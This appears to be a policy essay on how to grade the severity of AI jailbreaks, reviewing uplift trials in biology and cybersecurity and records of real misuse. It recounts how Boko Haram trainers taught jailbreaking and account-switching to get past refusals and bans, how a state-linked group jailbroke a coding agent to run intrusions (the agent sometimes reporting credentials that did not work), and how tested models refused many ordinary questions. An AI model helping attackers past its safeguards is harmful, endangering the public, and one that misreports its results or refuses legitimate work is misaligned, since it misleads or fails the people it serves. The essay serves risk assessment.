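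Resilient Cyber expects much of the work of accounting for deployment context to fall to the organisations that use the models. It doubts that most will do it, because most never did it for CVSS. Those organisations are still the right ones to judge an agent. A bank, for example, knows which accounts its agent can access and who has to approve a transfer, and the model's developer usually doesn't. The bank could start from the developer's grade and raise it for its own systems. A published CJS-0 might do harm if the bank took it as permission to ignore a jailbreak that lets customers misuse its agent.

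The same approach doesn't work for text or code, which an attacker can copy from one product and use anywhere. No customer can adjust the grade to reflect that danger, so the developer's grade has to include it. A workable scale might therefore have two parts, one for help that an attacker can use elsewhere and another for what the model can do where it is installed.

OWASP, an organisation known for its lists of the most important software security risks, is developing a broader scale called AIVSS, which had reached version 0.8 by the time Resilient Cyber wrote about it. AIVSS covers many kinds of AI vulnerability besides jailbreaks, including tampering with training data, and concentrates first on agents. Its designers have also borrowed from SSVC's decision trees. Resilient Cyber would like Anthropic's work to merge with an effort of this kind, partly because companies that grade flaws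 in their own products have a credibility problem. (Its author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS. So are people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.)

Resilient Cyber most fears that every developer and regulator will have a separate scale, leaving security staff to translate between them. Some of the existing grades can't be translated at all. For example, a technique that worked perfectly on every model and every subject would score 10 out of 10 on JEF, but it would be CJS-0 if the only hacking help it produced was what a free scanner could already do.

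## Experiments on whether AI helps more than other sources

A jailbreak is CJS-0 if it gives attackers nothing beyond what they already have, so rating one requires knowing how much the model adds. The most direct way to find out is to give a model to some people and not to others, then compare how they do. Researchers have run several such experiments, mostly in biology. On written problems, people with recent models have done far better than people with only the internet, but in a large laboratory trial the difference was small and uncertain.

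### How an uplift trial works

These experiments are usually called uplift trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes uplift as a change attributable to having AI. The hard part is showing that AI caused the change, because people who choose to use a chatbot may be keener or better educated than people who don't, and would perhaps have done better anyway.

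Random assignment can help show whether a chatbot adds anything to web search. Suppose a researcher recruits 100 beginners at lock-picking and randomly assigns 50 to a treatment group, with web search and a chatbot, and 50 to a control group, with web search only. Everyone gets the same kind of lock and one afternoon to open it, and an assistant who doesn't know who was in which group records which locks were opened. Since chance decided the groups, a large difference in how many locks they opened is probably due to the chatbot.

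Now suppose that 10 people in the control group open the lock (20%) and 15 in the treatment group do (30%). The best estimate is that the chatbot adds ten percentage points. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with this result:

difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without the chatbot, and n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes. The interval runs from a 7-point decrease in the success rate to a 27-point increase. It includes zero, so the researcher would report no statistically significant difference. But it also includes increases that would more than double the success rate, so a trial of this size can easily miss an important effect.

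Experiments need more participants when success is rare. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests a treatment group of at least 100 as a starting point for detecting success that happens about 1% of the time. With 100 people, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Raising it to 95% would take about 300 people.

Keeping AI away from the control group is also getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now have AI built in, so people in the control group may get AI help without looking for it. Participants may also break the rules, especially if there is a bonus for doing well, or share findings with the other group. Researchers can block AI tools on the control group's computers, but then they are comparing the model with an internet without AI, and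 fewer and fewer attackers are limited to that.

### The first trials

Two trials from January 2024 shaped the debate, although the models they tested are now long out of date. In one, the research institute RAND had teams of three play malicious groups planning a biological attack (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). The 12 teams were split evenly across four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and the other two also had a language model. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

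Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), half of them for biology and half for operations. The researchers combined the two scores:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

Under this formula, a plan that is good in one respect but very weak in the other gets a low viability score. One team scored 4.5 for operations but 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability of only 2.37.

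Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, so a gap at least that large would occur about 64% of the time if the models made no difference. But 12 teams is a very small sample. A rough calculation from the published statistics shows that the data are consistent with models changing the average score by anything from a loss of a little over a point to a gain of nearly a point.

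RAND nevertheless announced that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this might overstate the results, since the researchers had looked only at planning.

Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a language model. RAND ran three extra teams, all with models. Two knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of all 15. The third team, whose members were skilled at jailbreaking, ranked first.

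The chat logs suggest that the team owed its biology score mainly to careful reading of academic papers rather than to jailbreaks. It didn't use the model for the central tactics of its plan. It also finished late and missed the experts' review meeting, where the other plans lost more than half a point on average. Several ordinary teams went back to searching the web because one of the two models refused so many of their questions.

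The other trial, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested 100 people working alone. Fifty had biology PhDs and laboratory experience, and fifty were students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. All participants completed five written tasks. Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale. Experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the results as "at most a mild uplift".

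The lack of significance depended partly on how OpenAI did the statistics. The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance, so OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, for example, a result needs a p-value below 0.001 to count as significant. OpenAI noted that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction. It also pointed out that such methods are meant to prevent false alarms, but missing a dangerous capability may be much worse than a false alarm.

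The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse. The students used the ordinary version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. This may be why they gained less, but they also knew less biology, so we can't tell from the trial which difference mattered.

### Anthropic's trials of written plans

By 2025 the gap was much larger. That May, Anthropic reported a trial in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (the report published alongside the model). Participants in groups of 8 to 10 had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for people with only the internet, 42% for those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for those who also had the stronger Opus 4. Anthropic had removed the safeguards from both models.

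Anthropic expresses the result as a ratio:

uplift = average score with the model / average score with the internet alone

Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 and Sonnet 4's was 1.70. Before the trial, Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of 5 would bring significant additional risk, and had treated anything up to 2.8 as acceptable. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out the danger, and released the model with stricter safeguards.

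That was sensible with so few participants. If the control group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of 3.15. The control group's 25% also limited the ratio to 4, even for a perfect score, so no model could have reached 5, however dangerous it was. Anthropic had a second threshold, for raw uplift of 0.8 or more. The high average also doesn't show that every participant's plan, with or without Claude, contained critical failures.

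The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, describes a trial in which Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or defence, 16 hours to write a complete virology laboratory protocol. Graders counted how many of 18 possible errors each protocol contained. Any one of these errors would make the whole procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures out of 18 |
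|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The group with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six people who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 critical failures notable.

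People using Opus 4.6 did worse than people using the older Opus 4.5, but it would be surprising if the newer model were really less helpful. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to fit in their 16 hours and the Opus 4.6 group had three, and the average of ten people can vary a good deal by chance. The model working as an agent, with more tools, did at least as well as the typical person using it, so the person's expertise may not have added much to the written protocol.

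In June 2026, Anthropic described further exercises with Claude Mythos 5, mostly without giving scores. Five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological attack and reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but experts who tested the plans found critical gaps in all of them. In a similar chemical exercise, non-experts with the model did significantly better than non-experts with only the internet.

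A third exercise concerned protecting crops from disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three teams that included a specialist, which suggests that the model made up for a lack of specialist knowledge. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders guessed would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. But every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure how they would have done without it.

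*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence for the next model, Mythos 5.1, objects to how much depended on a few people's opinions. It agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the rare expertise needed for a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. But it notes that the expert testing may have involved fewer than ten people, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and that Anthropic hadn't disclosed any independent check. It also points out that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with only basic technical training. For those models, Anthropic relies on its safeguards to keep that help from the wrong people.

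### Novices at a computer

Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran a broader test of novices, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). They gave 57 people problems from eight sets, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks that took up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could use several leading models from 2025 and check one against another.

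Zhang and colleagues report that people with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, so it overstates the change in accuracy. The odds of a right answer are

odds = p / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of getting it right. At 5% accuracy the odds are about 0.053. Multiplying them by 4.16 gives 0.22, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%. The published estimate is that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so the novices got roughly three and a half times as many answers right. That is still a very large effect.

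The design was weaker than a fully randomised trial. The study randomly assigned each of the 47 participants with technical backgrounds to one condition. The other ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without AI. Using the same people in both conditions removes differences in ability, but it means only ten people supplied the answers for six of the eight sets.

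On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 27.7% with the models and 5.1% without them. Experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2% and the novices using models scored 25.3%. The novices were not getting all the help the models could provide, and they may improve with practice.

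The models gave no advantage on one set of problems, where people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%. Everyone working on that set had received the main scientific paper on the subject. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this changed the task from finding the right source to reading it. If so, much of a model's benefit comes from picking out the right source. The result calls for some caution, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

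These models kept their safeguards, yet 89.6% of the people using them gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly reduced misuse. But some of the questions came from ordinary academic tests, which a model has little reason to refuse, and no one in the study was asking for help with an actual attack. A fairer conclusion is that the safeguards did little to stop novices from learning dual-use biology, so an attacker who needs only that kind of help doesn't need a jailbreak.

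### Novices in a laboratory

Unlike the participants above, those in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had to do practical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant experience worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum and the charity Sentinel Bio.

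Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous biology. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks. They received safety training and a list of goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

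The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks. Together, these tasks resembled the work of producing a virus, though the virus in the trial was harmless.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells, among people who completed the programme | 62.5% | 79.7% |

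People with the models did slightly worse on the main outcome. Their success rate was 0.79 times that of people without the models, but so few people succeeded that the confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have greatly lowered or greatly raised the success rate.

Hong and colleagues had expected many more successes. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would finish the core tasks, and a separate panel of experts and forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

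The evidence for some benefit comes from the smaller tasks. The difference between the groups' success at growing cells just missed statistical significance in the full sample (p = 0.059) and reached it among people who completed the programme (p = 0.025). Leaving out dropouts can bias a trial if people leave the two groups for different reasons, but here 13 people left one group and 12 left the other. People with models also grew cells successfully about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

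The team then broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the group with models. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered outcome. Still, "no uplift" is a poor description of the trial given this estimate. The models probably helped beginners somewhat, and probably didn't triple their chances at a typical task.

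### Why plans and laboratory work give different results

A popular explanation is that beginners lack tacit knowledge. A beginner can read in a lock-picking guide that the pick should press lightly, but has to learn by feel how lightly. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text describes badly.

This may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people attempted basic laboratory work, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. The pilot was too small to settle much, but Hong and colleagues also found that more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, a task that had seemed likely to need a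 mentor. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 essay from SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, and that inexperience is therefore a weak defence.

The models also gave bad advice. In the hardest planning task, people with models asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group did, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often got the details wrong. An expert might correct such a mistake, but a novice is unlikely to notice it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents SecureBio and RAND's analysis of the participants' conversations, which found that the models had often been wrong and that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

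If beginners failed because they lacked hands-on skill, a better chatbot might not help them much. But the 2025 result is already out of date if they failed because the chatbot gave them wrong information. Rodriguez and colleagues' work makes wrong information a more likely explanation than it seemed in February, but more accurate advice doesn't necessarily lead to more successes at the bench. Only another laboratory trial could show how much difference it makes.

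Some of the disagreement also comes from the scoring. Graders gave partial credit for written plans, while the main outcome in the laboratory was all or nothing. Anthropic's 2025 trial would have shown no uplift under an all-or-nothing rule, because every plan contained critical failures and both groups would have scored zero. When Hong and colleagues gave credit for partial progress, their trial showed an advantage from the models too. Partial credit measures how much closer a model brings someone to success. That matters much more if the person can keep going for months and fix the remaining mistakes than if they will give up or can't tell what went wrong.

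Participants who used the models heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells than those who used them lightly. Over the eight weeks, participants who had models came to think them less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that they would have helped. An assessor who has never tried to follow a chatbot's instructions in a laboratory might also overestimate how much a model helps.

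Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concludes in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that existing tests don't give strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons, largely because the tests reveal so little. It still thinks Anthropic was largely justified in tightening the safeguards on Opus 4. These positions are consistent, since a developer may reasonably take precautions against a risk it can't yet measure.

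### Cybersecurity

Testing whether a plan works should be easier in cybersecurity than in biology, because a researcher can safely find out in an afternoon whether an attacker's program breaks into a test machine. A trial could have beginners attack a practice network, some with an AI model and some without, and count how many in each group got in.

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) describes more modest experiments on defensive tasks. In one, 34 people sorted genuine emails from phishing attempts, and in the other, 24 people looked for intrusions in records of network traffic. Each person first worked alone and then did a new set of examples with an AI assistant. There was no separate control group, so practice or an easier second set could account for some of any improvement. Each set also had only six emails or four traffic samples. Even a large improvement would reveal little about attackers,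 because recognising a phishing email is a different skill from breaking into a network.

The biology results can't simply replace the missing figures. A model can run code but can't do physical lab work, so a cyberattacker may be able to hand over most of the work instead of learning to do it. The relevant comparison may then be between the model acting as an agent and existing hacking tools, with the attacker's skill hardly mattering. This makes it harder to use trials in which a beginner had to do the work by hand to judge capability gain under CJS, which covers only cybersecurity.

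### From a trial to a particular jailbreak

An uplift trial compares a model with the internet, but an attacker without a jailbreak can still use the same model with its safeguards working. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people scored 63% with the unrestricted version of Opus 4, 38 points more than with the internet. If they would have scored 45% with the safeguarded version (an invented figure), a perfect jailbreak would have added 18 points.

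A trial with safeguards removed gives a rough upper limit on what a jailbreak of that model could add for similar people doing a similar task. Real jailbreaks would usually add less, because they take time to find and can make the answers less accurate, and the developer may ban the user halfway through.

In the 2025 trial, Anthropic also tested a weaker model, Sonnet 4, with its safeguards removed. Its users scored 42%, about 21 points below Opus 4's users. A perfect jailbreak of Opus 4 would therefore have added about 21 points for an attacker who already had an unrestricted model about as good as Sonnet 4. The true gain may well be lower, because the groups were small and Anthropic tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the final one. But 21 points is still a substantial gain, and an assessor who assumed that any unrestricted chatbot could fully replace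 the best one would have missed it.

To measure the effect of a particular jailbreak, researchers would need at least three groups: one with the internet, one with the safeguarded model and one with the jailbreak. None of these trials had all three. RAND's teams and OpenAI's students lost some time to working safeguards, but neither trial included a comparable group using the same model without safeguards.

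The upper limit also applies only to the models tested. The laboratory trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and a jailbreak of a late-2026 model could add considerably more. However, the choice of baseline can lead a study to overstate what a jailbreak adds. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, and Hong and colleagues blocked AI for their control group, but an attacker in 2026 can download a capable open-weight model.

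The participants are also not much like attackers. Recruiting a truly representative group is probably impossible, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Volunteers work for an hourly wage and stop when the trial ends, whereas a determined attacker might persist for a year. But an attacker would also have to buy materials without raising suspicion and set up somewhere to work. The laboratory trial supplied both, and even then only 9 of 153 people completed the core tasks.

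Trials are too slow for grading a jailbreak on the day someone reports it. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. A developer could run a smaller version in a few days by giving the same written problems to people with the safeguarded model and to people with the jailbreak. This would compare how well people do with and without the jailbreak, but it wouldn't show whether anyone could carry out the instructions.

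## What records of real misuse show

Unlike uplift trials, police files, developers' threat reports and interviews with former fighters cover people who wanted to hurt others. Some of these people used AI models even though they had other sources, and some used jailbreaks. It is much harder to tell whether the models made a difference, because nobody saw the same people plan the same attack without a model.

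### The Las Vegas explosion

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the truck exploded. Seven people nearby had minor injuries, according to PBS's *One killed after Tesla Cybertruck catches fire and explodes*. Police said six days later that he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack (Fortune, 2025).

The police released slides of his questions. He had asked about explosives, how to set them off, and where he could legally buy guns and fireworks along his route, according to a news report stored in the AI Incident Database. A second article, in Fortune (2025), pointed out that the public had some idea of what he asked but not of what ChatGPT answered. OpenAI told the Las Vegas Review-Journal and other outlets that the information was already publicly available online, and that ChatGPT had also warned him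 against harmful or illegal activities.

These accounts don't mention a jailbreak, and OpenAI's statement suggests that he didn't need one. A model should answer some of his questions anyway, such as whether fireworks are legal in Arizona. The case is therefore little help in judging how severe any jailbreak is. It fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better, since the fireworks question was dangerous because of his plan, which he could keep to himself.

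OpenAI's reply is a marginal-risk argument, and a plausible one here. Livelsberger was an Army Green Beret who had deployed twice to Afghanistan, so he presumably knew more about weapons than most people, and anyone can look up a state's fireworks law. But OpenAI had an obvious interest in making that argument. Without ChatGPT's answers, outsiders can't tell whether it gave him a few scattered facts or picked out the ones that mattered and put them together.

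*Guardrails Under Test* describes a way to check a claim like OpenAI's, which Tech Against Terrorism, a counterterrorism organisation, piloted in 2026. For each prompt, the testers ran equivalent web searches, assembled what a competent person would find in a comparable time, and graded how much further the model's answer went. Without jailbreaks, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about explosives or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond the public sources. Most of the models were open-weight, and two had no safeguards left. Investigators who have Livelsberger's conversations could run the same comparison on the answers he received.

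Sometimes the model plainly contributes little to an attack. DW reported that in May 2025 a 16-year-old wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. He didn't need a manifesto to stab them, so if that was all the help he got, the injuries would probably have been the same without it. A list of attacks involving AI would still include this one.

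### Jailbreak training in Boko Haram

The most detailed account of violent groups using jailbreaks comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from both of the movement's rival factions, one of which is aligned with Islamic State.

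Members of the Islamic State faction said foreign trainers visited repeatedly between 2023 and 2025, bringing laptops and showing commanders how to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that a former commander said he first saw OpenAI's logo at such a workshop. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that both factions then set up AI teams of five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools and had to pass their questions up the chain of command.

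By these accounts, the chatbots helped to design explosive devices, identify captured weapons, plan attacks and work out afterwards what had gone wrong. Some of this took a jailbreak. When the chatbots refused some requests about explosives and attack planning, trained users got around the refusal, asked the foreign trainers for help or tried a different chatbot. But The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle* reports that one former commander told Juelich he could simply ask a chatbot how to build a bomb and it would tell him. Other questions, such as how to repair a vehicle, would be unlikely to trigger a safeguard. So the interviews don't show how much of this help the group could have got without a jailbreak.

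The group had been fighting since 2009 and could also draw on experienced commanders, foreign advisers and the internet. Juelich told the news agency AFP, in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that the chatbots added step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions. Former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. One said that the group had once sent 200 fighters and lost 60, and had since learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. He may be right that AI helped, but the group could have learned the same thing from losing 60 fighters.

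Much work can remain after a model has answered. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes fighters who could not get past a trench around a military base. They had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film and asked a chatbot how to do it. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, and the group later used the technique in an attack. The idea came from the film and the skill from practice, so it is hard to say how much the chatbot contributed. No developer could sensibly have blocked a question about how to jump a motorcycle.

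Juelich doesn't claim that AI made possible any attack that the group couldn't otherwise have carried out, and she didn't measure how much the group's capabilities improved. ASIS International quotes her report as saying that parallel improvements enabled complex operations, such as coordinated drone attacks at several sites, which no single improvement would have allowed. That claim is about the combined effect of the improvements, so it leaves open whether the group could have made them without AI.

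A Google spokesman told The New York Times that the company's experts had reviewed the research and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". Google has a reputation to protect. The former fighters remember useful answers, but memory isn't a good measure of uplift. To find out who is right, someone who knows explosives would have to check the conversations themselves.

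The accounts are also becoming dated, since most concern 2024 and the companies say their safeguards have improved since then. But gaps evidently remain. According to Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, the US Government Accountability Office reported on November 18, 2026, that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them.

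People who judge a jailbreak by its output can fairly cite the explosives requests, since safeguards exist to block such help and the group says it received it. The case is harder to assess by marginal risk, because members used six companies' chatbots interchangeably. Fixing one jailbreak might have achieved almost nothing, even if fixing all of them would have made a real difference. Juelich told the Washington Examiner (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026) that one provider's strong safeguards don't make society safer if other companies neglect theirs.

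The interviews also weaken one argument for treating a jailbreak of a monitored product as less serious, because the AI teams kept several accounts and moved between them. In the earlier example, where monitoring catches 5% of harmful requests, someone with one account who needs 50 answers has about an 8% chance of getting them all. With five accounts, the chance rises to about 87%, if each catch loses them one answer and one account. Bans are therefore much less effective against an organisation that can pay for several subscriptions than against a lone amateur.

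### Cyber operations in developers' reports

Developers publish threat reports about accounts they have caught misusing their models. For example, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be Chinese state-sponsored had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack roughly thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The group had to jailbreak the model first. Anthropic estimated that the model then did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

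The attackers mostly relied on existing open-source hacking tools, which the model operated for them. The jailbreak added little in technique, since anyone could download the same tools, but it did supply labour. A state-backed group could presumably have hired people to do this work, so the likely gain was in speed and in the number of targets it could attack at once. The model also sometimes reported obtaining login details that turned out not to work, and checking for such mistakes used up some of the time saved.

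This case supports judging a jailbreak by its deployment more strongly than the other two do. The same jailbreak in a chatbot without tools would have produced advice that professional hackers hardly needed. Anthropic could also see the agent's actions, whereas OpenAI could see what ChatGPT told Livelsberger but not what he did with it. Still, the account is Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't check the 80% to 90% figure. That figure also measures how the group divided the work, not how much less it would have achieved without Claude.

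There is less evidence about ordinary criminals. Gleave and a co-author mention that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, but don't describe what the models supplied. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, write that cybercriminals' use of AI had not yet significantly disrupted the cybercrime ecosystem. A jailbreak could still be very valuable to one gang without changing cybercrime as a whole. Their assessment could also go out of date quickly as models like Mythos become more widely available.

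### What the records leave out

A developer sees only the activity on its own accounts. If a group asks one chatbot about a weapon, another about a target and a third about an escape route, each company may see a fairly ordinary question. Intelligence agencies and researchers hold other information. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that there is no safe way to combine all this information, and she has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company staff could do so.

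Misuse of open-weight models is harder to record, because someone who runs one on a private computer has no account with the developer and leaves no log there. This matters for the dispute about availability because a developer that bans an attacker can't tell whether the attacker gave up or switched to an open-weight model. Threat reports therefore can't show how many attackers switch successfully, and the scarcity of known cases involving open-weight models isn't evidence that attackers avoid them.

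The records also mostly leave out failures. Police examined Livelsberger's ChatGPT history because a truck had exploded. If someone else asked similar questions, got confused and lost interest, police had no reason to investigate. *Guardrails Under Test* adds that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier, and include only the cases that led to a charge. An assessor therefore can't work out from such records what share of attackers succeed with a model, or compare it with the share who succeed without one.

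Lists of incidents have the same gaps. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) counts more than 30 public cases of terrorism, extremism or mass violence in which someone used AI as an operational assistant. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The count is good evidence that attackers use AI, but the death toll includes any deaths that would have happened without it.

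Summaries can also make the evidence seem stronger than it is. The OECD's *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, states that AI directly improved the group's capabilities. Juelich's interviewees believed this, but she did not measure it. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate the severity of incidents in the AI Incident Database. It warns that the reports are voluntary and vary in quality, and that its patterns are only indicative.

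Sceptics can make the opposite mistake and read too much into a lack of cases. Glazzard and colleagues argued that AI had made terrorists more efficient without giving them new capabilities, and that many feared uses remained hypothetical. They cited the terrorism researcher Thomas Hegghammer's observation that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI because they had no operational need for it. Shortly afterwards, Juelich's study described units that had been using it for about two years. This use had gone unrecorded because fighters in camps in northeast Nigeria don't publish their chat histories, and for a long time nobody had asked them about it. The broader argument made by Glazzard and colleagues still holds up fairly well, since most of what Juelich's interviewees described was greater efficiency.

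Even a complete set of logs would not show what the attacker would have done without the chatbot, which is the hardest question. Small Wars Journal notes that plotters have long used forums, social media and messaging apps to get this kind of knowledge, so many of them would have found some help, though it might have been riskier. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a GovAI report, says future AI could make plotters more skilled or make them harder to detect, for example by sparing them the need to contact other people. An accomplice who knows as much as the chatbot may talk to the police, so even when the same information is available elsewhere, getting it can be much riskier for a lone attacker.

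## Who should grade a jailbreak

A model's developer holds most of the records that would show what an attacker gained from a jailbreak, and usually decides how severe the jailbreak was. In June 2026 the US government rejected Anthropic's judgment about Fable 5. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, citing Politico, reports that Dario Amodei argued in three phone calls with officials that the bypass didn't amount to a jailbreak that would let people use the model without its guardrails. David Sacks said that Anthropic had put its consumer model ahead of safety. Few others could form a view, because Amazon's report was confidential. Katie Moussouris says she was the only outside expert to read it, according to *Feds freaked over Fable 5* (2026).

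### What a grader needs to know

To score what a jailbreak adds, a grader has to know what a competent attacker can already do and try the same task on other models. Anthropic tried at least eight other models after Amazon's report. An outside researcher could run the same comparison for simple software flaws, but would have more trouble with dangerous tasks. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a researcher who has found universal jailbreaks, point out in their August 2026 essay that probing a model for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies. The usual promises not to sue good-faith security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

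Facts about deployment are even harder to get. Only the developer can see how many accounts have tried a technique and whether its monitoring caught them. The person reporting the jailbreak may know some useful facts, such as which product they used, but often nobody asks. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers said they need to know the model's version and whether the person reached it through a website, an API or another company's product, yet most forms ask only for the model's name. Only two forms ask whether the flaw is already public, although the people who handle reports called this critical for deciding what to fix first.

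A developer is therefore the best-informed grader available, at least for its own model.

### Developers as graders

According to Gleave and Barton-Cooper, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that give researchers a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic decides which jailbreaks qualify at its "sole criteria and discretion", and uses an internal rubric to set the payment based on how detailed and accurate the answers are.

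As Anthropic describes it, that rubric leaves out what the attacker could have found elsewhere, which the company's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks includes. Anthropic may have taken this into account when it chose the biology questions, but the questions are secret too.

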